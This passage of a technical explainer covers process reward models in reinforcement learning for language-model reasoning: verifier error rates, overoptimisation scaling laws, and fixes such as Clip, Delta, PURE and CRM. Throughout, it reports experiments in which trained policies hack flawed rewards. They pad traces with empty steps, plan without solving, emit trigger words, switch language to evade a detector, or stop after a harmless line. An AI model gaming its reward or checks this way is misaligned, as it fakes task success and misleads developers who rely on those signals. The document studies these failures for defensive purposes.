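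The formula also applies to single steps. Qwen-PRM-7B's results on PRMBench give a t/a of only 1.4. If 30% of the candidates for a difficult step are correct, filtering with this PRM raises the share to 37%. Filtering with PRISM, which has a ratio of 1.9, raises it from 30% to 44%.

### Why more samples stop helping

Best-of-N selection with a yes-or-no verifier amounts to picking any one of the accepted traces. The verifier accepts a random trace with probability q = pt + (1 − p)a, so at least one of N traces passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. As N grows, this approaches 1, and the chance of ending up with a sound trace approaches the sound share above. Agrawal and colleagues state the case in which the verifier never rejects a sound trace (t = 1):

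best-of-N ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p)a)

With a = 0.1, the ceiling is 81% for p = 0.3 and 34% for p = 0.05. In the easier case (p = 0.3), eight samples include at least one accepted trace 97.5% of the time, so further sampling adds almost nothing.

A real PRM gives graded scores, and a larger N acts like a stricter cut-off. Accuracy then depends on the ratio t/a among the very highest scores. If sound traces dominate there, accuracy keeps rising past the yes-or-no ceiling. If the highest scores mostly go to flawed traces, accuracy falls as N grows, as it did slightly for the outcome-supervised model that Lightman and colleagues tested on easy problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that small-scale tests cannot predict this limit. A test with few samples gives little information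 about the top of the score range.

### Several wrong steps in one trace

A flawed trace often has more than one wrong step, which should make it easier to catch. Suppose a filter keeps a trace only if every step scores above a cut-off, and the PRM scores each wrong step above it with probability a. If the PRM's errors were independent, a trace with m wrong steps would pass with probability aᵐ, which is one in a thousand for a = 0.1 and m = 3.

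The PRM's scoring errors are unlikely to be independent. Later steps usually build on earlier ones, as in the flawed price trace, and whatever made the first mistake look acceptable is still in the PRM's input when it scores the later steps. A policy with a misconception also tends to repeat it, often in the same words.

Suppose instead that one flawed trace in ten rests on a misconception that the PRM always misses, and that it always catches the other nine. The false-positive rate per step is still 10%, but a trace with three wrong steps now passes 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

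Gupta and Joshi report correlated errors in related settings. In one study, a checker assessed eight answers to each problem, and its failures on the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that. In another, a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. Neither study measured error correlation between the steps of a trace.

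Correlation between samples can raise best-of-N accuracy without reducing the share of flawed traces in a filtered dataset. Suppose the PRM accepts every flawed trace on one problem in ten and none on the other nine. With p = 0.3 and many samples, best-of-N is then right on nine problems and right 30% of the time on the tenth, an average of 93% instead of 81%. Flawed traces still make up 19% of a filtered dataset, but they all come from the same tenth of the problems, so a student model is trained repeatedly on the same few mistakes.

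### How training multiplies a small advantage

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate how often the policy will end up writing each step. Let π₀(s) be the reference model's probability of writing step s at some point in a trace, π(s) the trained policy's probability, and r(s) the step's score. Training maximises

Σ π(s) r(s) − β Σ π(s) log[π(s) / π₀(s)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot improve the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be equal for all steps:

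r(s) − β log[π(s) / π₀(s)] − β = constant

Solving for π(s) gives

π(s) = π₀(s) × exp(r(s)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each step's probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales. For two competing steps, Z cancels, and the odds change by a factor of exp(score gap/β).

Suppose the reference model writes a flawed step 2% of the time and a sound one otherwise, and the PRM scores the flawed step 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of the flawed step grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 0.02 to 3.03, so the policy writes it about 75% of the time. The table gives the flawed step's final probability for other values, starting from the same 2%.

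| Score gap in favour of the flawed step | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 75% | 3.3% |

The first column uses the β from *DeepSeekMath*. Even at that β, a gap of 0.02, like the one between the second steps of the two price traces, does little harm. Small gaps matter more in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation acts roughly like lowering β when the scores are close together.

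A β of 1 removes nearly all the damage from a score gap of 0.5 when the flawed step scores higher, but also nearly all the benefit when the sound step does. The formula describes the end of an ideal optimisation, and actual runs usually stop earlier. A step that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero.

### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of increasing optimisation against preference models, which score whole responses by how much a person would like them. Human labels were expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

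The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: d(c − kd)
- reinforcement learning: d(c − k log d)

The constants c and k depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = c/(2k), after which more selection lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with N up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, while changing the size of the policy hardly moved the peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

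Overoptimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

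√min(log M, K)

A policy should therefore move no further than about log M from its starting point. Increasing M from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles this limit and increases the gain by about 41%. The law closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, under both best-of-N and direct reweighting of the policy. None of this work used PRMs, so the constants do not apply to step scores.

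Why does the gold score fall at all? Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of real quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The fraction shrinks as the noise grows but never becomes negative, so ordinary noise can make the proxy score misleading without making the policy worse. The fall must come either from noise with a different distribution or from errors of another kind. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to search pressure, which drives the policy towards outputs where the proxy extrapolates poorly.

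### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do in GRPO. A correct attempt receives a reward of 1 with probability t, and a wrong one with probability a. The average difference between them is

J = t − a = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. If w is the share of attempts that are wrong, it changes over training as

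dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where t in dw/dt stands for time, η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive J makes the share of wrong attempts shrink towards zero. At J = 0 it drifts, and a negative J makes it grow until the policy gets everything wrong. The last factor is zero when every attempt is wrong, so training cannot start on a problem that the policy never solves.

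Repeated selection can exceed the best-of-N ceiling, which applies to a single round. With a = 0.1 and t = 1, the verifier has J = 0.9, so repetition should eventually lead to perfect accuracy. Suppose p = 0.05 and the policy learns to reproduce exactly the traces that pass. One round of selection raises the sound share to 34%. If the verifier's errors are independent between rounds, a wrong trace that passed by chance has only a 10% chance of passing again. The odds that a trace is sound therefore grow tenfold each round, and the sound share reaches 84% in the second round and 98% in the third.

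Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty and randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
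| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The theory's other claim, that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, is untested here because every run ended after 1,410 updates.

False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the σ in the equation can explain this. When 12.8% of attempts are correct, σ is about 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so the false-negative run should initially learn about 2.3 times as fast. It actually gained 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the false-positive run.

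J is a less reliable guide for some other models. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Exploitable errors can ruin a policy

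A PRM's errors usually repeat, because most PRMs give the same step in the same context the same score every time. A flawed trace that passes once will therefore pass again. In the example with p = 0.05, the second round of selection would accept everything that survived the first, and the share of sound traces would stay at 34%. If the policy can also learn which feature got a flawed trace accepted, it can produce that feature more often.

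Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect answer checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another any output containing "python". The table gives accuracy on new questions after 500 training steps.

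| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Neither trigger word is related to arithmetic, but their effects were very different. With "Certainly", the policies opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. Once nearly every output earned a reward, there was little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the policies wrote code-like text followed by an invented output, and training reinforced that instead of arithmetic.

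To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have if the checker made no errors. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than the others. They then ran 51 further experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

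| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The policy trained on "reason step by", a common phrase associated with wrong answers, collapsed into repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rare enough that correct answers became dominant before the phrase spread. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau whether they were common or not.

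The initial error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how training will turn out. In one experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Training still went worse than with the full range, probably because the one-sided error pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The faulty rule involving the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote the word during training.

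The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting it, since a correct answer was always rewarded and so earned more on average.

These errors were planted in an answer checker on one simple task. A PRM has many errors at once, and its graded scores can favour a flawed step without accepting it outright. Still, the two factors apply directly to a line like "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%". That line leads to wrong answers, so if a weak policy already writes it often and the PRM reliably scores it above the correct step, it has the features that caused collapse on the simple task.

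### Do false negatives only slow progress?

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a verifier has no false positives, its false negatives only slow best-of-N selection. For example, if 5% of sampled traces are sound (p = 0.05) and the verifier rejects half of the sound ones, it takes 91 samples instead of 45 to have a 90% chance of accepting one, but every accepted trace is sound.

Under the acceptance formula, rejecting sound traces lowers the ceiling when there are also false positives. With a = 0.1 and p = 0.3, rejecting half of the sound traces lowers it from 81% to 68%. With p = 0.05, it drops from 34% to 21%. PRISM still accepts nearly half of the wrong steps on PRMBench, so the proof, which assumes no false positives, does not apply to it. By this measure, its false negatives were still a worthwhile tradeoff, because t/a rose overall.

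A KL penalty can make the loss permanent even without false positives. Under random errors, the expected scores of sound and flawed traces differ by J, so the exponential formula multiplies the odds of a sound trace by exp(J/β). Starting from p = 0.05 with β = 0.1, a perfect verifier raises the share of sound traces above 99.9%. A verifier that rejects 70% of sound traces and accepts no flawed ones has J = 0.3 and raises the share only to 51%, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues derive the corresponding result for GRPO, where the penalty leads to a stable mixture of right and wrong attempts that depends on J. Their "rate, not fate" conclusion therefore applies only without the penalty.

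Experiments also provide evidence that false negatives lower final accuracy. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that rechecks answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Repairing false negatives this way sped up training and, by Gupta and Joshi's figures, raised the final result from 51.8 to 54.5. In the arithmetic experiments, randomly rejecting half the right answers lowered OLMo's accuracy by 13.5 points but Qwen's by only 1.5. Egashira and colleagues class this as a delay, and a longer run might have closed the gap, but developers also train for a limited number of steps.

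False negatives do the least damage when the policy can avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen and OLMo with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. Both models stopped using the mark, so their final accuracy stayed within half a point of normal. When the checker instead rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which could stop the language detector from classifying the response as English.

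## Why does adding up step scores reward padding, and does another rule fix it?

Adding up step scores can ruin a policy even if the PRM scores each step sensibly. The sum grows with every step that scores above zero, so a policy can raise it by writing more steps instead of better ones. Other rules remove this incentive, for example by capping the scores or counting only the lowest one. Most of them reward stopping early instead, because a shorter trace has fewer steps that could lower its score.

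### How a score of 0.12 becomes a reward of 120

Suppose a PRM correctly gives a low score of 0.12 to the step "Step nothing." If the reward is the sum of the step scores, repeating that step 1,000 times adds 1,000 × 0.12 = 120. The sound price trace earns only 7.75, from step scores that total 2.75 and a bonus of 5 for the correct answer. Just 42 empty steps add 5.04, which is more than that bonus.

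The problem can also occur outside language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that, in any task that ends, a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with a PRM in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. The reward was the sum of the PRM's step scores plus an answer check with five times the weight. The PRM started from the same base model and learned from hard Monte Carlo labels, with eight continuations per step. After one pass through the training data, the policy's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2%.

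Meanwhile, the policy's traces had become much longer. One problem asks for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, … The trace opens with "Understand pattern." (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers." (0.97), and gets to "Solve." (0.93) without doing any mathematics. Later steps include a lone emoji (0.20), "Step ready." (0.12) and "Step nothing." (0.13). The total reward was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the trace must have had more than 140 steps.

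None of these steps is false, which is probably why a PRM trained to separate correct steps from wrong ones scores the opening lines so highly. The empty steps at the end score poorly, but they still increase the policy's reward.

Simple corrections for length did not solve the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps at the end, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, padded versions still scored higher than the original. Averaging the step scores failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, presumably because that sentence, "The answer is: 110", scores well and raises the average.

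### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two corrections that put a limit on the total. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and discards anything above zero:

r′ₜ = min(rₜ − η, 0)

No step can now add more than 0, so the trace's total cannot exceed 0, and an extra step either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. With η = 0.9, the 1,000 empty steps lower the total by 780 instead of raising it by 120. Padding that scores above the threshold, such as "Understand pattern." at 0.98, leaves the total unchanged.

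*Delta* rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one. The last step of a trace with K steps gets no PRM reward, because the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. Nearly everything then cancels:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁ = r₁

The PRM's contribution to the whole trace is therefore the first step's score, which is at most 1 however long the trace is. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. For step t, the PRM rewards in that sum reduce to rₜ, so the step's credit is its own score plus the answer bonus, and later padding cannot change it. The policy still gains by choosing the highest-scoring next step, so "Understand pattern." can earn more than a real calculation that scores 0.90.

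The table gives accuracy on MATH when the policy always picks its most probable next token.

| Added to the answer check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Sum of PRM scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Sum of normalised PRM scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the damage. After normalisation, a step that scores below average lowers a trace's total, but each step above average still raises it.

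Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to the answer check. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using the PRM with both corrections changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the answer check alone.

### Scoring a trace by its worst step

In best-of-N selection, developers often rank traces by their lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the reward hacking seen with PRMs to this mismatch. Its method, PURE, uses the lowest step score in training as well.

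Let w be the position of the lowest-scoring step. PURE gives step t the credit

- Gₜ = r_w, if t ≤ w
- Gₜ = 0, if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. Steps after it get nothing because they cannot change the minimum.

Existing training code adds up future rewards, and PURE gets the same result without changing that code. It transforms the scores first, with a softmax that gives low scores more weight:

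r*ₜ = rₜ × exp(−rₜ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the weight of the worst step approaches 1 and all the other weights approach 0. The sum of the transformed scores from step t onwards then approaches r_w if t is at or before the worst step, and 0 if t is after it, which matches the definition above. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1.

Suppose that the PRM catches the error in the flawed price trace this time and scores its steps 0.97, 0.20 and 0.92. Before subtracting any baseline, the two rules assign this credit:

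| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Transformed score | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises from 80 to 100 | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.000 | 0.201 |
| A fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25% | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| So the price is 80 again | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Summing the step scores gives the flawed trace 2.09 and the sound one 2.75, which ranks them correctly. Adding six empty steps that score 0.12 each raises the flawed trace to 2.81 and reverses the ranking. If a trace is instead scored by its lowest step, the same six steps lower the flawed trace from 0.20 to 0.12.

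The softmax only approximates the minimum, so some padding can still raise the total. If the policy adds 1,000 steps that score 0.95, each has a tiny weight, but together they raise the total from 0.20 to about 0.47. A lower temperature (T) would reduce this effect, but in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 gave an average benchmark score of 45.6, against 42.8 for both T = 0.01 and T = 1.

Cheng and colleagues also compare the rules on a trace from an actual run, a problem about rotating a complex number, with three planning steps followed by six solution steps. Under the sum, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps get negative credits, so training would teach the policy to plan and not to solve. Under the minimum, with T = 1, all nine credits are slightly negative, and the lowest is at the first step that the PRM marks as wrong. Cheng and colleagues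 call the PRM's low scores reasonable, but the trace's answer, 6 − 5i, is correct, so the PRM was mistaken. The example still shows how each rule distributes blame across the steps.

### What happened in training with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. They compared three rewards: the PRM alone, answer checks alone, and the PRM plus answer checks for a random tenth of the problems.

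Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. The run that also checked answers for a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point. Both kinds of run were stable for over 200 steps when they used the minimum step score instead. The table gives the average benchmark scores under the minimum.

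| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM plus 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM also made learning faster. Runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems as runs that used only answer checks.

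The lead of 53.3 over 49.3 depends almost entirely on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the combined run scored 82.5% and the other two runs each scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages for that model lie between 45.3 and 46.0. The combined reward also did best on the other two base models, so it probably helps, but by less than the 4-point lead suggests.

The table also makes the PRM-only runs look better than they were, because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. Under the minimum rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to hack the PRM at training step 270. The PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Every PRM-only run eventually did this, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same result with two other PRMs under PURE's rule. Without trusted answers, a developer would have no simple way to tell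 which checkpoint to keep.

The reward hacking took three forms. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, policies planned solutions but didn't carry them out. One policy, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms" but never calculated a value.

Another policy put its whole solution into a single step because its training used a different baseline, which subtracted an average step reward once for every step. A trace with more steps lost more for the same total reward, so the policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps. The PRM then gave the whole solution a single score.

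When step scores were combined by taking their minimum, training with the PRM alone ended with policies that wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step from left to right, without access to what follows, so it gave these openings high scores. Taking the minimum makes this worse, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A policy that stops after one harmless line avoids the risk of a lower score.

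### A collapse that the answer checker caused

Training can still collapse when the reward includes a check against trusted answers. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward but doubled the PRM's weight. No long, highly repetitive trace passed the answer check in the first 360 steps, but a few did at step 361. By step 365, after five updates, rewards and accuracy had collapsed, and the policy then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

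Cheng and colleagues conclude that the accepted repetitive traces caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but giving such traces a reward of 0 did not help much. They attribute this to the policy switching to near-synonyms when it repeated itself, which their repetition detector could not recognise. That is plausible, but it means they never observed a run without the suspected cause.

### Minimum against mean

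In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the minimum step score with the mean, keeping all other settings the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on medical exam questions, using a medical PRM and no answer key.

Training on the mean step score raised the PRM's reward to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum step score, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The price example shows how padding can raise the mean, since ten extra steps scored at 0.95 lift the flawed trace from 0.70 to 0.89.

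Fan and colleagues argue that the minimum step score can improve only when the weakest step improves. But a policy can also raise the minimum by leaving out the weakest step or merging it with its neighbours. Their method guards against one version of this by giving a reward of 0 to any trace without a readable answer. This safeguard is stronger on multiple-choice questions than elsewhere, because the policy at least has to choose one of a few options.

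### Potential-based shaping

An older result in reinforcement learning describes a way to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Let the state s be the question plus the steps so far, and let the *potential* Φ(s) be any estimate of how promising that state is. *Potential-based reward shaping* adds to each step the reward

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is a discount on future rewards, usually 1 for language models. With γ = 1, the sum over a trace telescopes as it does in Delta, and only the two ends remain:

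total added = Φ(finished trace) − Φ(question)

If the potential of every finished trace is set to zero, the total is −Φ(question), which is the same for every trace that answers the question, so adding it cannot change which trace is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds however bad the potential is, and even if it changes during training. A developer could therefore use a flawed PRM as the potential, and retrain it midway, without changing the optimal policy.

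Finished traces must have zero potential, because otherwise the final potential stays in the total. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that in GRPO with one reward per trace, the shaping reward then becomes the reward model's score for the finished response. Such a reward can favour a wrong answer unless something else ensures that right answers score higher. If the final potential is zero, every trace in a group gets the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average, so the PRM has no effect. Shaping can then help only through the credit it gives to individual steps. *TACO* (2026), which uses this form of reward to train models to use tools, accordingly treats the theorem as a "soundness argument" and claims no guarantee for its GRPO training.

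*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods from this tradition to PRMs. The simpler one, GRM, subtracts the trace's average step score from each of its step scores. The flawed price trace's scores of 0.97, 0.20 and 0.92 become 0.27, −0.50 and 0.22, which add up to zero before rounding. The adjusted scores of every other trace, padded or not, also add up to zero, so the answer check alone decides which trace has the highest total. The other method, ADOPS, changes the PRM's rewards only where they would otherwise give the highest total to a wrong answer or a lower total to a right one.

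Forbes and colleagues tested both on about 84,000 stored traces from VersaPRM, a dataset with every step labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the trace whose step labels and answer reward added up to the highest total.

| Rule | Wrong answers with the top reward | Right answers below the top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

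The percentages are shares of all traces. The 44.8% overstates the harm, since a right answer that loses to another right answer does not reduce accuracy. Wrong answers at the top are more serious, and Delta produced more of them than the plain sum did. Delta's total depends on the first step's label, and a wrong trace can easily begin with a good step. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from the proofs. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy with either method, so how well these two methods work in practice is unknown.

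The theorem also has limits that no experiment would remove. It applies to the optimal policy, but real runs stop long before reaching it, and a misleading potential can steer training toward worse policies along the way. The theorem also preserves whichever policies were optimal under the original reward. If that reward only checks the answer, the trace that reaches 75 by computing 80 − 5 is as good as the sound one, and the PRM can't change that while the guarantee holds. A developer who wants a PRM because answer checks ignore bad reasoning therefore has to give up the guarantee.

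### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the PRM predicts as well as how its scores combine. Their model, CRM, estimates h(t), the probability that the trace goes wrong at step t given that it was right until then. The probability that it is still right at the end is the product

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K))

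and the reward for each step is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards add up to log S. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, an extra step can't raise the total. If CRM assigns each of 1,000 padding steps a 99% probability of being safe, together they lower the total by about 10.

CRM learns from whole traces. Training raises S for traces with a correct final answer. For the others, it lowers S and raises the predicted probability of an error at the step labelled as the first mistake. This ties the step scores to the outcome, whereas an ordinary PRM learns each step's label separately.

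Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. The theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply here, because the potential of a finished trace is not zero. In their runs without answer checks, there is also no other reward whose best policy could be preserved, so CRM's resistance to hacking has to come from the model itself.

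That resistance was considerable in their experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Without answer checks, the average score was 48.5 with CRM, 42.2 with PURE and 36.9 with an ordinary PRM. The policy trained with the ordinary PRM began producing long, repetitive traces. The average was 43.7 with answer checks alone and 49.7 with CRM and answer checks together. Some of the benchmarks are so small that a few problems can change the score substantially. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, adding answer checks to CRM lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

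In the most informative result, an ablation, Zhang, Shan and colleagues applied the same logarithm to an ordinary PRM's scores, which gave it the same rule as CRM. The policy trained this way produced shrinking responses and scored 16.6% on AIME24. The rule by itself favours short traces, so CRM's stability must owe a lot to how CRM was trained. CRM also failed when the reward was 1 − h(t) without the logarithm. Responses shrank then too, although a sum of positive rewards should favour longer ones, so the rule's arithmetic does not explain every collapse.

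*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) also rewards changes in a prediction about the whole solution, in this case an estimate of how useful the steps so far are. When combined with answer checks, this reward made training more stable than ordinary PRM scores did, but reward hacking appeared again in the experiments without answer checks.

### Step-GRPO

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum can put too much weight on a harmless detour. They instead take a weighted average of the step scores, with weights that depend on each step's score and position, and divide it by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. The average cannot exceed 1, so padding lowers the highest reward a trace can get, from 0.57 with three steps to 0.14 with 1,000.

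But the weighting can almost erase the penalty for an error that the PRM has detected. The formula adds a bonus to each step's score for coming early, then gives more weight to steps with higher resulting values, which is the reverse of what PURE does. With the published temperature of 0.3, the flawed price trace, with scores of 0.97, 0.20 and 0.92, gets a reward of 0.548, while the sound trace gets 0.549.

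Step-GRPO still performed well in training. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME24, and the training cost about $38. In a comparison on a Qwen model, the weighted average learned faster and produced shorter traces than the minimum, mean or maximum. But all these runs also rewarded correct answers, and gave them more weight than the PRM's scores. No variant is described as a plain mean with the length divisor added, so the divisor may explain much of the gain.

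### Stopping early, and errors the PRM misses

The table applies the rules to four versions of the price trace. In the flawed trace, the PRM gives the wrong step a low score (0.97, 0.20, 0.92). The padded version adds 1,000 steps that each score 0.95, and the truncated version stops after "The price rises from 80 to 100". Bold marks the highest reward when there is no tie.

| Rule | Sound | Flawed | Flawed and padded | Truncated |
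|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.75 | 2.09 | **952.09** | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 | **0.97** |
| Minimum | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.97** |
| Clip, η = 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.70 | **0** |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.26 | −1.72 | −53.02 | **−0.03** |
| Delta | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| GRM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No rule ranks the sound trace first. Summing the step scores ranks a padded trace above it, and the next four rules rank a trace that never answers the question above it. Delta and GRM avoid both mistakes because they barely use the PRM to compare whole traces.

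With a bonus of 5 for the correct answer, the sound trace scores highest under every rule except the sum, where the padded trace still scores much higher. This fits the experiments, in which answer checks stabilised training under bounded rules but not under the sum. When a problem has no trusted answer, the developer needs another way to test whether the trace finishes the task. The simplest is to require a readable answer, although a policy can pass that test by guessing.

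All of these rules also rely on step boundaries that the policy controls. A policy that removes its line breaks can hide a weak step inside a longer one, as happened in one of the PURE runs. Fixed-length segments would prevent that, but they would split the steps the PRM learned to judge.

Changing the aggregation rule does not help when the PRM misses an error, as the original scores of the two price traces showed. An answer check would reject the flawed trace but pass the one that computes 80 − 5 = 75. If the PRM also accepts the false rule behind that calculation, the trace can score as high as the sound one under any aggregation rule in the table.

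## What do models learn when the reward cannot be raised by adding steps?

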